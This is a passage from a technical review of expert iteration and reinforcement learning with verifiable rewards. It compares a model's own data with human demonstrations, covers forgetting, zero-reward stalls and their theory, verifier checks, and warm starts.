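In the main comparison, the model's own data include up to ten solutions per problem, while the human data have only one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues ran a smaller test on about 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They trained one model on a human solution to each question and another on a single model-written solution, picked at random. The model-written solutions still gave better results. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

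Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. An outside solution may use steps or wording that are unlikely under the model, so training has to change the model more to fit it.

However, a second experiment shows that a stronger model from the same family may be a better source of solutions than either people or the model being trained. The smaller PaLM 2-S did better when trained on one PaLM 2-L solution per question than on human solutions, even though the human data covered more questions. When trained on several PaLM 2-L solutions per question, it also did better than when trained on its own accepted outputs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having solved more of the training questions.

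Later work makes the size of these gains look less certain. When Chaudhry compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, the fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on the measure that Singh and colleagues also used. But the two results do not contradict each other, because Chaudhry used a newer model and different problems, and did not test human solutions.

### Does the model's own data cause less forgetting?

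Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. After each run, they tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

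Both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The supervised fine-tuning runs used solutions written by other models. DeepSeek R1 made up to 16 attempts at each mathematics question, and the researchers kept one with the right final answer, which gave them a solution for 96% of the questions. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry solutions.

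A higher learning rate can increase both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With GRPO, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry questions, the supervised trade-off was no better for larger models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

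Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the policy's own outputs and also learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Source of the outputs | Learns from wrong outputs? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the current policy | yes | low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the current policy | no | low |
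| Supervised fine-tuning | another model | no | high |
| SimPO | other models | yes | high |

1–0 Reinforce weights outputs in the same way as RLVF. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so the protection against forgetting in this test came from using the policy's own outputs. Lai and colleagues (2025) had also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to learning from negative examples. The four-way test is evidence against that explanation, though it covers only one task and one small model.

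### Why would on-policy data protect old abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained policies on the new task. Filtering keeps this divergence small because, among all distributions that contain only accepted outputs, the filtered distribution π⁺ is the closest to the original policy.

In the running example, the original policy writes (1, −1) in 20% of its samples and (−2, 3) in 5%. The table gives the divergence KL(π_new‖π) for several policies whose samples the verifier would always accept.

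| What the new policy writes | Divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) in 80% of samples, (−2, 3) in 20% | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| always (1, −1) | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| always (−2, 3) | log 20 ≈ 3.00 |
| always a valid proof that had a probability of one in a million | log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 |

Filtering gives the first row. A demonstrator may give any of the other rows, and the verifier accepts them all. Euclid's algorithm gives the second row, which happens to be close to what this policy already writes. Training on a source with unusual habits would move the policy much further from its current outputs.

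Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that repeated policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy whose outputs are always accepted. The proof assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class. They acknowledge that neural networks generally do not satisfy this assumption. The theorem also uses the divergence in the direction shown in the table, while the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π_new).

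They tested the idea on a small image-recognition network. The network first learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained only on digits. Any digit label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The images therefore had many equally correct labelings, much as one pair of numbers has many valid proofs.

Across training methods, the divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing (R² = 0.96). The divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%. The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71).

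In the same small network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would minimize the divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The distribution of those labels is exactly π⁺, which a first round of filtered fine-tuning trains on. So, at least in this toy setting, a batch round from the base model protected old abilities better than online training.

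Language models may behave differently, because the training set contains only a few samples from π⁺ and fine-tuning usually makes several passes over them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the online version on language models but not the batch version. They found that supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So demonstrations from another model need not cause extra forgetting if they are close enough to what the policy already writes.

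In a test of the batch version, Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2 showed no major loss on any of the 23 varied tasks in Big-Bench Hard after training with ReST-EM. Restarting from the base model in each round may have helped. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, the APPS score was similar, but the HumanEval score was much lower.

The large drop in AIME accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw also fits this explanation, since most of their fine-tuning data came from larger models. But all of the data came from narrow tasks in Lean, and they did not test training on only the policy's own outputs, so the drop may have come from the narrow tasks rather than from using other models' outputs.

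Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they have not tested the relationship on the largest models. All their outside data came from other models, so they did not measure how much a model forgets when it is trained on human solutions.

### Robot demonstrations

Collecting human demonstrations is especially laborious in robotics, where a person has to guide the robot through each task. Zhang and Shah's *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* presents VERITAS, a method that replaces these demonstrations with the robot's own successful attempts.

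The method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene once and draws a path that the robot's gripper should follow.
2. The policy samples five short sequences of movements.
3. A program picks the sequence that stays closest to the path, and the robot carries it out.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. The policy trains on the successful attempts.

This is close to the original form of expert iteration, with a search as the expert. In tests on a real robot, the search raised success rates on four tasks from 34–42% to 56–60%. At a 58% success rate, the robot needs about 86 attempts to collect 50 successes.

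Zhang and Shah then trained policies on 20, 30, 50 or 100 attempts, either the robot's own or a human operator's. They used two types of policy, with two tasks for each, and gave every trained policy 20 trials. With 50 examples of putting a carrot on a plate, the success rate was 70% for the robot's own data and 65% for human data. With 100 examples, the rates were equal. On inserting a marker into a mug, the rates never differed by more than 5 percentage points. Zhang and Shah conclude that the robot's own data can match the efficiency of human demonstrations.

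The experiment is too small to establish that. With 20 trials per source, 70% and 65% are 14 and 13 successes. At these success rates, the difference between two policies has a 95% margin of error of about 30 points, so a sizeable advantage for either source could easily go unnoticed. Combining all four tasks and four dataset sizes would give 320 trials per source and reduce the margin to about 7 points. The similar results across tasks are therefore more informative than any single comparison.

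The path-following score is used only to choose between movements, so an attempt's success has to be judged another way. The paper's main text does not say who or what judged the real robot's attempts. If a person did, the data still required some human work, though much less than guiding the robot.

In simulation, training on 656 successful attempts raised the average success rate across four tasks by 9.7 points. Most of that gain came from stacking blocks, where the success rate rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks gained less than 4 points on average. The simulation experiments did not compare this training with training on additional human demonstrations.

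### Separating the author from the amount and the inputs

An experiment can show whether the source of the outputs matters only if both kinds of data have the same inputs and the same number of examples. Few of these comparisons meet both conditions.

| Comparison | Number of examples | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues: Transcript Learning alone or followed by RLVF | different | same distribution |
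| Singh and colleagues: ReST-EM or all human solutions | different | different |
| Singh and colleagues: one solution per question | same | same |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: GRPO or another model's solutions | different | almost the same |
| Zhang and Shah: robot or human attempts | same | same tasks, perhaps different starting positions |

Only the test with one solution per question clearly holds both constant. In the forgetting experiments, GRPO sampled 64 outputs per prompt, while supervised fine-tuning had one solution per prompt. Testing many settings makes the comparison fairer but does not make up for the missing solutions. In the robot experiment, the main text does not specify whether the human and robot attempts began from the same positions. Keeping only successful attempts could also leave the robot's data with a larger share of easy cases.

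Matching the inputs also has a drawback, since it excludes the questions on which human solutions could help most. Singh and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the MATH questions because the model had not solved them. In the earlier divisor example, a matched test could use only the 168 pairs that produced an accepted output, although Euclid's algorithm can supply a proof for all 1,000.

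The divisor task would allow a cleaner experiment, which Amit and colleagues did not run. One network could train on proofs from Euclid's algorithm and another on the policy's own accepted proofs, both with one proof for each pair the policy solved. A third could train on Euclid's proofs for all the pairs, including those the policy failed on. Comparing the first two networks would show the effect of where the proofs came from, and comparing the first and third would show how much the missing inputs matter.

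## Why does learning stall when the first policy gets nothing accepted?

Every run described so far started from a policy that already got some outputs accepted. Amit and colleagues state that RLVF needs a starting acceptance rate clearly above zero because it learns only from accepted outputs. Zhao and Kang write that if the first policy is bad, the verifier accepts nothing and "no learning happens".

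### An empty training set

Suppose a round samples 16 outputs for each of 1,024 pairs of numbers, and the verifier rejects all 16,384. The batch version then has nothing to fine-tune on. In the online version, every update is multiplied by V, which is 0 for a rejected output, so the parameters don't change. Either way, the next round samples from the same policy and is just as likely to have every output rejected.

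The gradient estimate from those samples is exactly zero, even if the true gradient is not. For one input, the true gradient is

∇p(x) = p(x) · E[∇log π(y | x), given that the verifier accepts y].

If p(x) is 0.000001, a million samples produce one full-sized update on average, and the rest produce zeros. The estimate is correct on average, but a run with 16,384 samples will almost certainly produce only zeros.

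The extra terms in common reinforcement-learning methods don't change this. GRPO makes no update when every output in a group is rejected. The drift penalty in RLVR doesn't help either, because the policy usually starts out identical to the reference model, where the penalty is already at its minimum. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this the zero-reward barrier and report that several more elaborate methods failed to overcome it on a graph-search task.

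*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests several methods that update the policy even when every output fails. One gives each output in an all-rejected group a weight of −1, which makes those outputs less likely. Other outputs must then become more likely, but the rejections give no information about which ones. If p(x) is zero, these updates average to zero, so they only add noise.

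If p(x) is small but positive, all-rejected groups still carry a little information. With 16 samples per input, they supply about one sixteenth of the average update. This follows from the fact that ∇log π averages to zero over all the policy's outputs.

Heckel and colleagues found mixed results on whether to keep updates from groups in which every output was rejected. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a set of arithmetic puzzles, starting from an accuracy of about 2.5%, ignoring these groups made training less stable and the final result worse. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, starting from 1.3%, these groups dominated the gradient, so the researchers ignored them for the first 50 or 100 steps. In both runs, the starting model already got a fair number of outputs accepted. At 2.5% accuracy, a batch of 8,192 outputs contains about 200 correct ones.

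### Zero, or too rare to find?

A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. If a valid output exists and fits within the length limit, plain sampling will therefore produce it with some positive probability. An acceptance rate of exactly zero needs a different cause:

- The input has no valid output.
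- The length limit is shorter than the shortest valid output.
- The sampling program discards unlikely tokens, as many do, and every valid output needs one of them.
- The verifier has a fault and rejects everything.

If a policy gives correct outputs zero probability, drawing more samples won't help. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes zero as an absorbing state, which means the probability stays at zero however long the policy trains.

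In all other cases, the outcome depends on how p compares with the sampling budget. With n samples, the expected number of acceptances is np, and the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. The table uses the 16,384 samples from above and assumes that every input has the same p.

| Acceptance rate p | Expected acceptances | Chance of none | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
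| 0.001 | 16 | below 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | 19% | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.16 | 85% | 300,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.016 | 98% | 3 million |

If each sample has a 0.0001 chance of being accepted, getting no acceptances in a run is slightly unlucky, and repeating the round will probably produce one. If the chance is 0.000001, you would need about 180 times as many samples as in the original run to have a 95% chance of at least one acceptance.

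A count of zero therefore gives little information about how small p is. After n rejections in a row, we can rule out values of p above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 16,384 rejections, that limit is 0.00018. The true value could be 0.0001 or many orders of magnitude smaller.

The acceptance rate is much smaller in the divisor task. As calculated earlier, an untrained network has a chance of about 10⁻²¹ of writing any particular nine-token answer. The input (212, 159) has 105 valid answers of that length, because we can keep adding (3, −4) to the coefficients, or subtracting it, until one of them no longer fits in a single base-210 digit. The acceptance rate is therefore about 10⁻¹⁹. Even 8 billion samples, as many as in Amit and colleagues' RLVF run, would yield on average only about a billionth of an accepted output.

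At the earlier price of $0.002 per checked attempt, getting the first accepted output costs about $2,000 on average when p is 0.000001, which a well-funded project might pay. For the untrained divisor network, it would cost more than $10 quadrillion.

### Why is the acceptance rate often tiny?

Long outputs give a policy many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the solution, it completes a 10-step solution in about 35% of its attempts. It completes a 100-step solution in only about one attempt in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰).

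Small differences in skill per step become large differences in p. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of the 100-step solutions, over 200 times as many as a policy at 90%. At 99%, it completes 37%. Expert iteration can therefore start with one policy and fail to start with another that is only slightly worse at each step.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the policy never recovers from one. A policy that corrects half of its mistakes effectively gets 95% of steps right. Correlated mistakes also raise p. Suppose the policy uses one of two methods with equal probability, and gets 99% of the steps right with one and 81% with the other. The average is still 90% per step, but the first method succeeds often enough to bring p to about 0.18.

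The problem also depends on the verifier giving only one verdict at the end. If it could check each step, a program could keep the correct steps and resample the wrong ones. At 90% per step, a 100-step solution would then take about 111 sampled steps instead of 38,000 complete attempts. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for learned verifiers. Filtering each step can turn generators with only a small chance of writing a correct next step into a system that reliably writes whole solutions. The divisor verifier can't be used this way because it checks only the finished answer.

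### An average can hide a stall

Two policies can have the same overall acceptance rate of 30% yet differ greatly in how much they can learn from their accepted outputs. If a policy has a 30% chance of success on every input, drawing eight samples per input produces at least one accepted output for 94% of the inputs. If a policy always solves 30% of the inputs and never solves the others, all its accepted outputs come from inputs on which it has nothing left to learn.

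In the second situation, the training set is large and every round appears to work normally, yet the acceptance rate may never rise. The policy can improve on the unsolved inputs only through what it learns from the solved ones. This can happen because all inputs share the same parameters, but more training on inputs the policy already solves every time provides little new information.

Counting the inputs with no accepted outputs helps tell these cases apart. With eight samples per input, about 6% of inputs should have no accepted outputs in the first case and 70% in the second. Earlier, the same comparison showed how uneven the problems were in the run by Wang and colleagues.

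When the policy's average accuracy is low, failing a problem 16 times is much weaker evidence that the policy can't solve it, because the problem may just need 50 attempts. On GSM8K, Heckel and colleagues started from an accuracy of 1.3% and found no correct answer among the 16 samples for most problems. At that accuracy, 81% of the problems would have no correct answer even if all of them were equally hard. Most were probably within reach, because accuracy eventually rose to around 80%.

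### How long does a small acceptance rate take to grow?

If the policy occasionally gets an output accepted, its acceptance rate can rise, but slowly at first. We can see how slowly from the toy model used earlier, in which a single adjustable number u sets the acceptance rate for one input through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A real network has many parameters and learns from many inputs at once.

The slope of p with respect to u is p(1 − p). Plain gradient ascent changes u at a rate equal to this slope, and each change in u changes p by the same slope again. Hence

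dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p appears because accepted outputs are rare, so the policy rarely updates. The other appears because a given change in u has little effect on p when p is small. Starting from p₀, the time to reach an acceptance rate of one half is

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

For small p₀ the first term is by far the largest, so a starting rate ten times smaller takes about ten times as long.

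A designer could instead sample until a fixed number of outputs pass before each update. Each update then follows the gradient of log p instead of p, so dp/dt = p(1 − p)², where t now counts updates. The number of updates needed grows only as log(1/p₀), but each accepted output takes 1/p samples on average. Adding up the samples over all updates gives the same formula as T above.

| Starting rate p₀ | Time under the plain gradient, at one sample per unit of time | Updates, at one accepted output each | Samples needed for those updates |
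|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 | 10,017 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 | 1,000,027 |

The figures are for a learning rate of 1, and a rate of 0.01 would multiply them all by 100. The last column matches the second because both rules learn from the same accepted outputs. Waiting for a fixed number of accepted outputs before each update reduces the number of updates, but not the number of samples needed.

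Under the plain gradient, doubling p from p₀ to 2p₀ takes half of the total time, and nine tenths has passed by the time p reaches 10p₀. A graph of the acceptance rate would look flat for most of the run and then rise suddenly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) discusses similar jumps after a plateau in real RLVR training. A flat curve can therefore come from either a slow run or a stalled one. A slow run still gets a few accepted outputs, so counting them distinguishes the two.

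The starting point matters so much because p₀ falls exponentially as u decreases. Lowering the initial u by 2.3 makes the wait ten times longer. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) reports that a slightly worse starting point can also lengthen training exponentially in a different one-dimensional model, where the learner gets a reward only close to a target value.

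Heckel and colleagues analyse a model that adjusts the probabilities of outputs directly and limits how far each step can move them. When all inputs have equal weight, their equation is dp/dt = p(1 − p), up to a constant. Starting from p₀ = 0.0001, p reaches one half after 9.2 units of training time. If each unit requires 1/p samples, the total is about 10,007 samples, which is the same scaling as in the toy model.

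They also prove that, when sampling takes most of the compute, the best weight for an input with small p is roughly proportional to 1/p. In their arithmetic experiment, methods that weight inputs this way reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for GRPO. But all the methods performed about equally until step 150 or 200, when accuracy was already near 74%. The gain seems to have come from hard problems that remained late in training, and the experiment does not show that the weighting speeds up the start. No weighting can shorten the wait for the first accepted output, which takes 1/p₀ samples on average.

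### Could a better algorithm avoid the wait?

A cleverer learner might find an accepted output sooner, but it can learn little from each failure if all failures look the same. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations. Only one opens it, and every wrong attempt gives the same result. Trying combinations at random takes a million attempts on average. A learner that never repeats a failure still needs about 500,000, because each failure rules out only one combination. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, about 33 attempts would be enough.

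Theorists use problems like guessing a lock's combination to prove lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. A language model differs from a thief guessing combinations because training has already made some outputs far more likely than others. *Coverage* measures how much probability the starting policy gives to good outputs.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a model that improves without an outside verifier. The model acts as its own verifier, and its score for an output is simply the log probability that it assigned to that output before training. The aim is to train it to give its single most likely complete output, y*(x), which sampling may rarely produce. They define the coverage coefficient as

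C = average over inputs x of 1/π(y*(x) | x),

where π is the starting model. This is the average number of samples needed to see the best output once.

The learner in their theorem can draw inputs, sample outputs from the starting model and read off each output's probability. It has to work for every possible starting model in some set Π. Suppose the trained model should give the best output more than half the time on all but a fraction ε of inputs. For a worst-case choice of Π, the total number of samples must then be at least on the order of

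C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))).

The number of samples therefore grows almost in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this limit, so filtering and imitating is about as efficient as a learner of this kind can be. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible outputs, which grows exponentially with their length.

Because C averages 1/π, a few very hard inputs can account for most of it. If one input in a thousand has a best output with probability 0.000001, that input adds 1,000 to C. Similarly, the hard pairs in the earlier divisor example accounted for nearly all of the samples needed to get an accepted output for every pair.

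The theorem does not apply directly to expert iteration with an outside verifier, where several outputs may be acceptable and the output the model ranks highest may be wrong. Huang and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the dependence on C by exploring unusual outputs. This method requires extra structure in the set of candidate models, so that the learner can use what it finds in one place to learn about others.

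Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a setting closer to expert iteration, in which an outside source scores the outputs. They count the scores the learner requests separately from the outputs it samples. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting policy. If the best policy always produces the same output, and the starting policy gives that output probability p, the coefficient is 1/p.

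The lower bound uses a problem with a single input and one hidden output that earns a high reward. The learner may sample from any policy in the class, including ones it has already improved. It has only three ways to find the hidden output. It can sample from the starting policy about as many times as the coverage coefficient. It can search for a parameter setting that makes the output likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Or it can ask for scores on at least an eighth of all possible outputs.

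The proof covers only policies whose scores are linear in their parameters. It also assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which limits how large the coverage coefficient can become.

Earlier exploration methods need few scores even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that also needs few scores and draws a number of samples that grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Needing few scores is valuable when each verdict takes a lot of work, for example when a person has to judge the output. It would save almost no computation on the divisor task, because each verdict takes a few arithmetic operations and nearly all the computation goes into sampling.

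Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proves a related result for tasks with many steps. The learner tries to find the best of a set of candidate policies, with no guarantee that any of them is good. Li constructs a task in which every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the learner can restart from intermediate states and a single well-chosen dataset would cover the situations that the candidate policies reach. Methods that estimate the value of each action can exploit this kind of coverage, under stronger assumptions.

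All these results concern worst cases, and a real task usually has more structure than a lock. A policy that learns to write valid proofs for small numbers has learned something about larger ones, whereas opening one lock reveals nothing about the next. The lower bounds rule out a method that works from every starting policy on every task, but a particular stalled run may still be fixable.

### What can a count of zero mean?

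A designer should check the rest of the system before concluding that the policy can't solve the problems, because the verifier returns the same rejection for a wrong answer, a right answer in the wrong format, a refusal, and an answer cut off by the length limit.

The quickest test is to run honest demonstrations through the same program that checks the policy's outputs. For the input (212, 159), the program should accept 53 with (1, −1). If it rejects that answer, the fault is in the verifier or in the code that reads the output, and training will not help.

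One accepted demonstration isn't enough to rule out the verifier as the cause of the stall. Completeness requires only that some honest prover gets every correct answer accepted. A verifier that accepted only the coefficients from the extended Euclidean algorithm would meet this requirement and still reject the valid proof (−2, 3). Amit and colleagues note that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover will be accepted. The test should therefore include several valid outputs, preferably in the policy's usual style.

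Reading a few dozen rejected outputs often reveals the other problems. A chat model may refuse the task, or surround its answer with so much explanation that the program cannot parse it. Chaudhry's control run, which rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, suggests that some of what looked like weak arithmetic was poor formatting.

It also helps to record the result of each check separately. Amit and colleagues trained a baseline network to write only the divisor, and it was almost always right, but the divisor verifier would reject every output for lacking the coefficients that serve as proof. Someone reading only the final verdicts could not tell this network from an untrained one, but the separate results would show that only the coefficients were missing.

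If the verifier and the format are fine, the designer can estimate a lower limit on the acceptance rate even when no output has been accepted. One pass through the network gives the probability that the policy assigns to a valid demonstration, and the acceptance rate must be at least that high. If several valid outputs are known, adding their probabilities gives a better limit. The limit can still be far below the true rate if the policy gives most of its probability to valid outputs that the designer did not think of.

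The probabilities of individual tokens show which parts of a valid answer a policy is unlikely to produce. For a nine-token answer, one policy might give the first eight tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the last, which marks the end of the number, a probability of 0.000001. Another might give each of the nine tokens a probability of 0.2. Both would produce the answer about once in two million attempts, but the first policy's difficulty is almost entirely in the end marker, while the second's is spread evenly across all nine tokens.

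Trained verifiers warrant more suspicion. Balcan and colleagues distinguish soundness errors, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one. A learned verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that might be wrong. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some types of verifier, allowing one more soundness error during learning can prevent arbitrarily many completeness errors.

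They consider completeness errors, where the verifier rejects a correct output, often less harmful because the policy can try again. That is reasonable when the policy usually succeeds and the errors are random. If the verifier rejects 90% of correct outputs at random, each accepted output takes ten times as many attempts on average, so a policy that would have had a few outputs accepted may get none. If the verifier always rejects the way the policy writes a correct proof, further attempts don't help. A more lenient verifier would accept more outputs, but when correct outputs are this rare, even a small rate of false acceptances could fill the training set with wrong ones.

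## How can a stalled run be started?

If the verifier works but accepts none of the policy's outputs, the designer has to intervene. They can train the policy on demonstrations first, add easier inputs, put a hint in the prompt, let the policy start partway through a correct solution, or check its work one step at a time.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the policy gets each step right 30% of the time, and any mistake ruins the output. The acceptance rate is then 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006.

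| Change | Acceptance rate | Average work for one accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000006 | 169,000 attempts of ten steps |
| A warm start raises success per step to 60% | 0.006 | 165 attempts of ten steps |
| An easier input needs only three steps | 0.027 | 37 attempts of three steps |
| The policy starts after seven correct steps | 0.027 | 37 attempts of three steps |
| A program checks each step, and the policy retries wrong ones | – | 33 single steps |

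The last figure is ten steps at 1/0.3 tries each. Without help, the policy writes about 1.7 million steps for every accepted output.

Giving the policy an easier input, or the first seven of ten steps, produces accepted outputs quickly, but the policy has not yet done the original task. How much this helps depends on how much of what the policy learns carries over to that task. Suppose the policy succeeds at each step 30% of the time, and training with the first seven steps provided makes the last three perfect but changes nothing else. The acceptance rate on the full task would rise to 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, and the next success would still take about 4,600 attempts. If all ten steps use the same skill, practice on the last three could instead raise success on every step to 60%, and the next success would take about 165 attempts.

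### How few demonstrations are enough for a warm start?

Amit and colleagues recommend a warm start, training on honest demonstrations before switching to RLVF. They describe this as adapted from a 2018 method by Nair and colleagues. Their own divisor run started from an acceptance rate of at least 40%, far more than the loop needs. With 2,048 outputs per update, a rate of 0.1% would supply about two accepted outputs.

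An older experiment shows that a warm start can be too small. In *Explicit Knowledge Transfer for Weakly-Supervised Code Generation*, Azerbayev, Ni and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open-weight language model, to solve the GSM8K word problems by writing Python programs. A checker ran each program and compared the result with the stored answer. Before training, they prompted the model with a few worked examples, sampled programs from it and kept the correct ones as a warm start. This gave them 43 programs for about 7,400 training questions.

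After fine-tuning on those 43 programs, the model found no new ones. It solved none of the test questions, even with 100 attempts at each. Before fine-tuning, it had solved 2.0% of them with the worked examples in its prompt. The run stalled even though its acceptance rate started above zero, because the model did not generalise from so few examples.

Azerbayev and colleagues then let other models write the programs and trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on one accepted program per question.

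| Source of the programs | Training questions with an accepted program | Approximate number of programs | Test questions solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.6% | 43 | 0.0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 19.5% | 1,400 | 8.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 39.7% | 2,900 | 12.4% |
| Codex | 93.0% | 6,900 | 32.9% |

This model may need somewhere between 43 and 1,400 programs to start the loop. That range is only a rough guide because the programs differed in source as well as number, and Azerbayev and colleagues do not report running the loop from any of the later models. The loop probably could have started from one of them, since a model that solves 12.4% of new questions in 100 attempts should find several hundred accepted programs in a first round on 7,400 questions.

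They also tested *knowledge distillation*, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. With GPT-J as the teacher and the same accepted programs, the student solved only 3.7% of the test questions in 100 attempts, compared with 12.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the teacher often found a correct program by chance when sampling at high temperature. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities also gives that program a low probability, while ordinary fine-tuning makes it likely.

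### When do demonstrations do harm?

A larger warm start can still make the policy worse if the demonstrations are too hard to imitate. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions from much stronger models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH fell from 49.4% to 42.6% after training on solutions from Gemini, and to 40.8% after training on longer solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The 3-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed on MATH but fell by 8 to 12 points on GPQA, a set of science questions.

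The effect of the fine-tuning on later GRPO training depended on the problems and the model. On MATH, a warm start on the full set of demonstrations raised scores by 16 to 18 points compared with GRPO alone. On NuminaMath-CoT, a harder collection, it raised the larger model's score by 6 points and lowered the smaller model's by 10. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small model may need several steps where a strong model's solution takes one, so it cannot reproduce that single step.

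Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) found a similar problem with human-written solutions. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. When they fine-tuned the model on human solutions for many passes, it memorised them and its outputs lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs. When they stopped early, it could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

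Fine-tuning on full human solutions gave a success rate of 2.0% on these problems, compared with 13.6% for GRPO without demonstrations. It is unclear whether the 2.0% was measured before or after reinforcement learning. Either way, Qu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning solved almost no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

The divisor network avoids this difficulty. It starts from random parameters, so it has no way of reasoning to lose, and the proofs generated by Euclid's algorithm all have the same form. A warm start is riskier for a model that already reasons well in its own style.

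### Can a better training method start from zero?

Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether changes to the reinforcement-learning method alone could start a stalled run. Their task uses a star graph, in which several branches meet at a central node. The prompt lists the links between nodes and identifies the centre and the end of one branch. The model has to write the path between those two nodes. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each.

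The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could reason in writing before it answered, but it never produced a correct path. Picking a branch at random and following it without error would give the right answer one time in ten, so the model was probably failing to trace even one branch.

They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.
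- VinePPO, which scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success. It estimates that chance by sampling continuations from before and after the step.
- Progress Rewards, which scores steps in a similar way but uses a second policy, called the prover, to write the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains for at least one success in N attempts and so encourages variety.

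All four methods stayed at zero on the hard graphs. A basic programming error is unlikely to be the cause, because all four learned a small version with three branches of three nodes, on which the model started at about 20%. VinePPO and Progress Rewards failed because their step scores also depend on successes. If every continuation fails, both before and after a step, the estimated change is zero.

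Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards much stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. The steps now got nonzero scores 50% to 60% of the time, but the policy still solved nothing and often filled its output with repeated characters or words. They suspect the provers behaved too differently from the policy. A step that lets a strong prover finish may not help a policy that cannot continue from there.

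Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for a different reason. When almost every attempt fails, the method gives the failed attempts very large negative weights. In a test on smaller graphs, these weights pushed the model into repeating the same characters. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model kept training stable, but the model still learned nothing.

Qu and colleagues report similar failures on their mathematics problems. They tried rewarding varied outputs directly, allowing larger updates towards rare successes, and training for success in k attempts instead of one. None of these methods helped the model solve more hard problems than ordinary GRPO did. The first two made the model's choice of next token increasingly random, and the third did worse as k increased.

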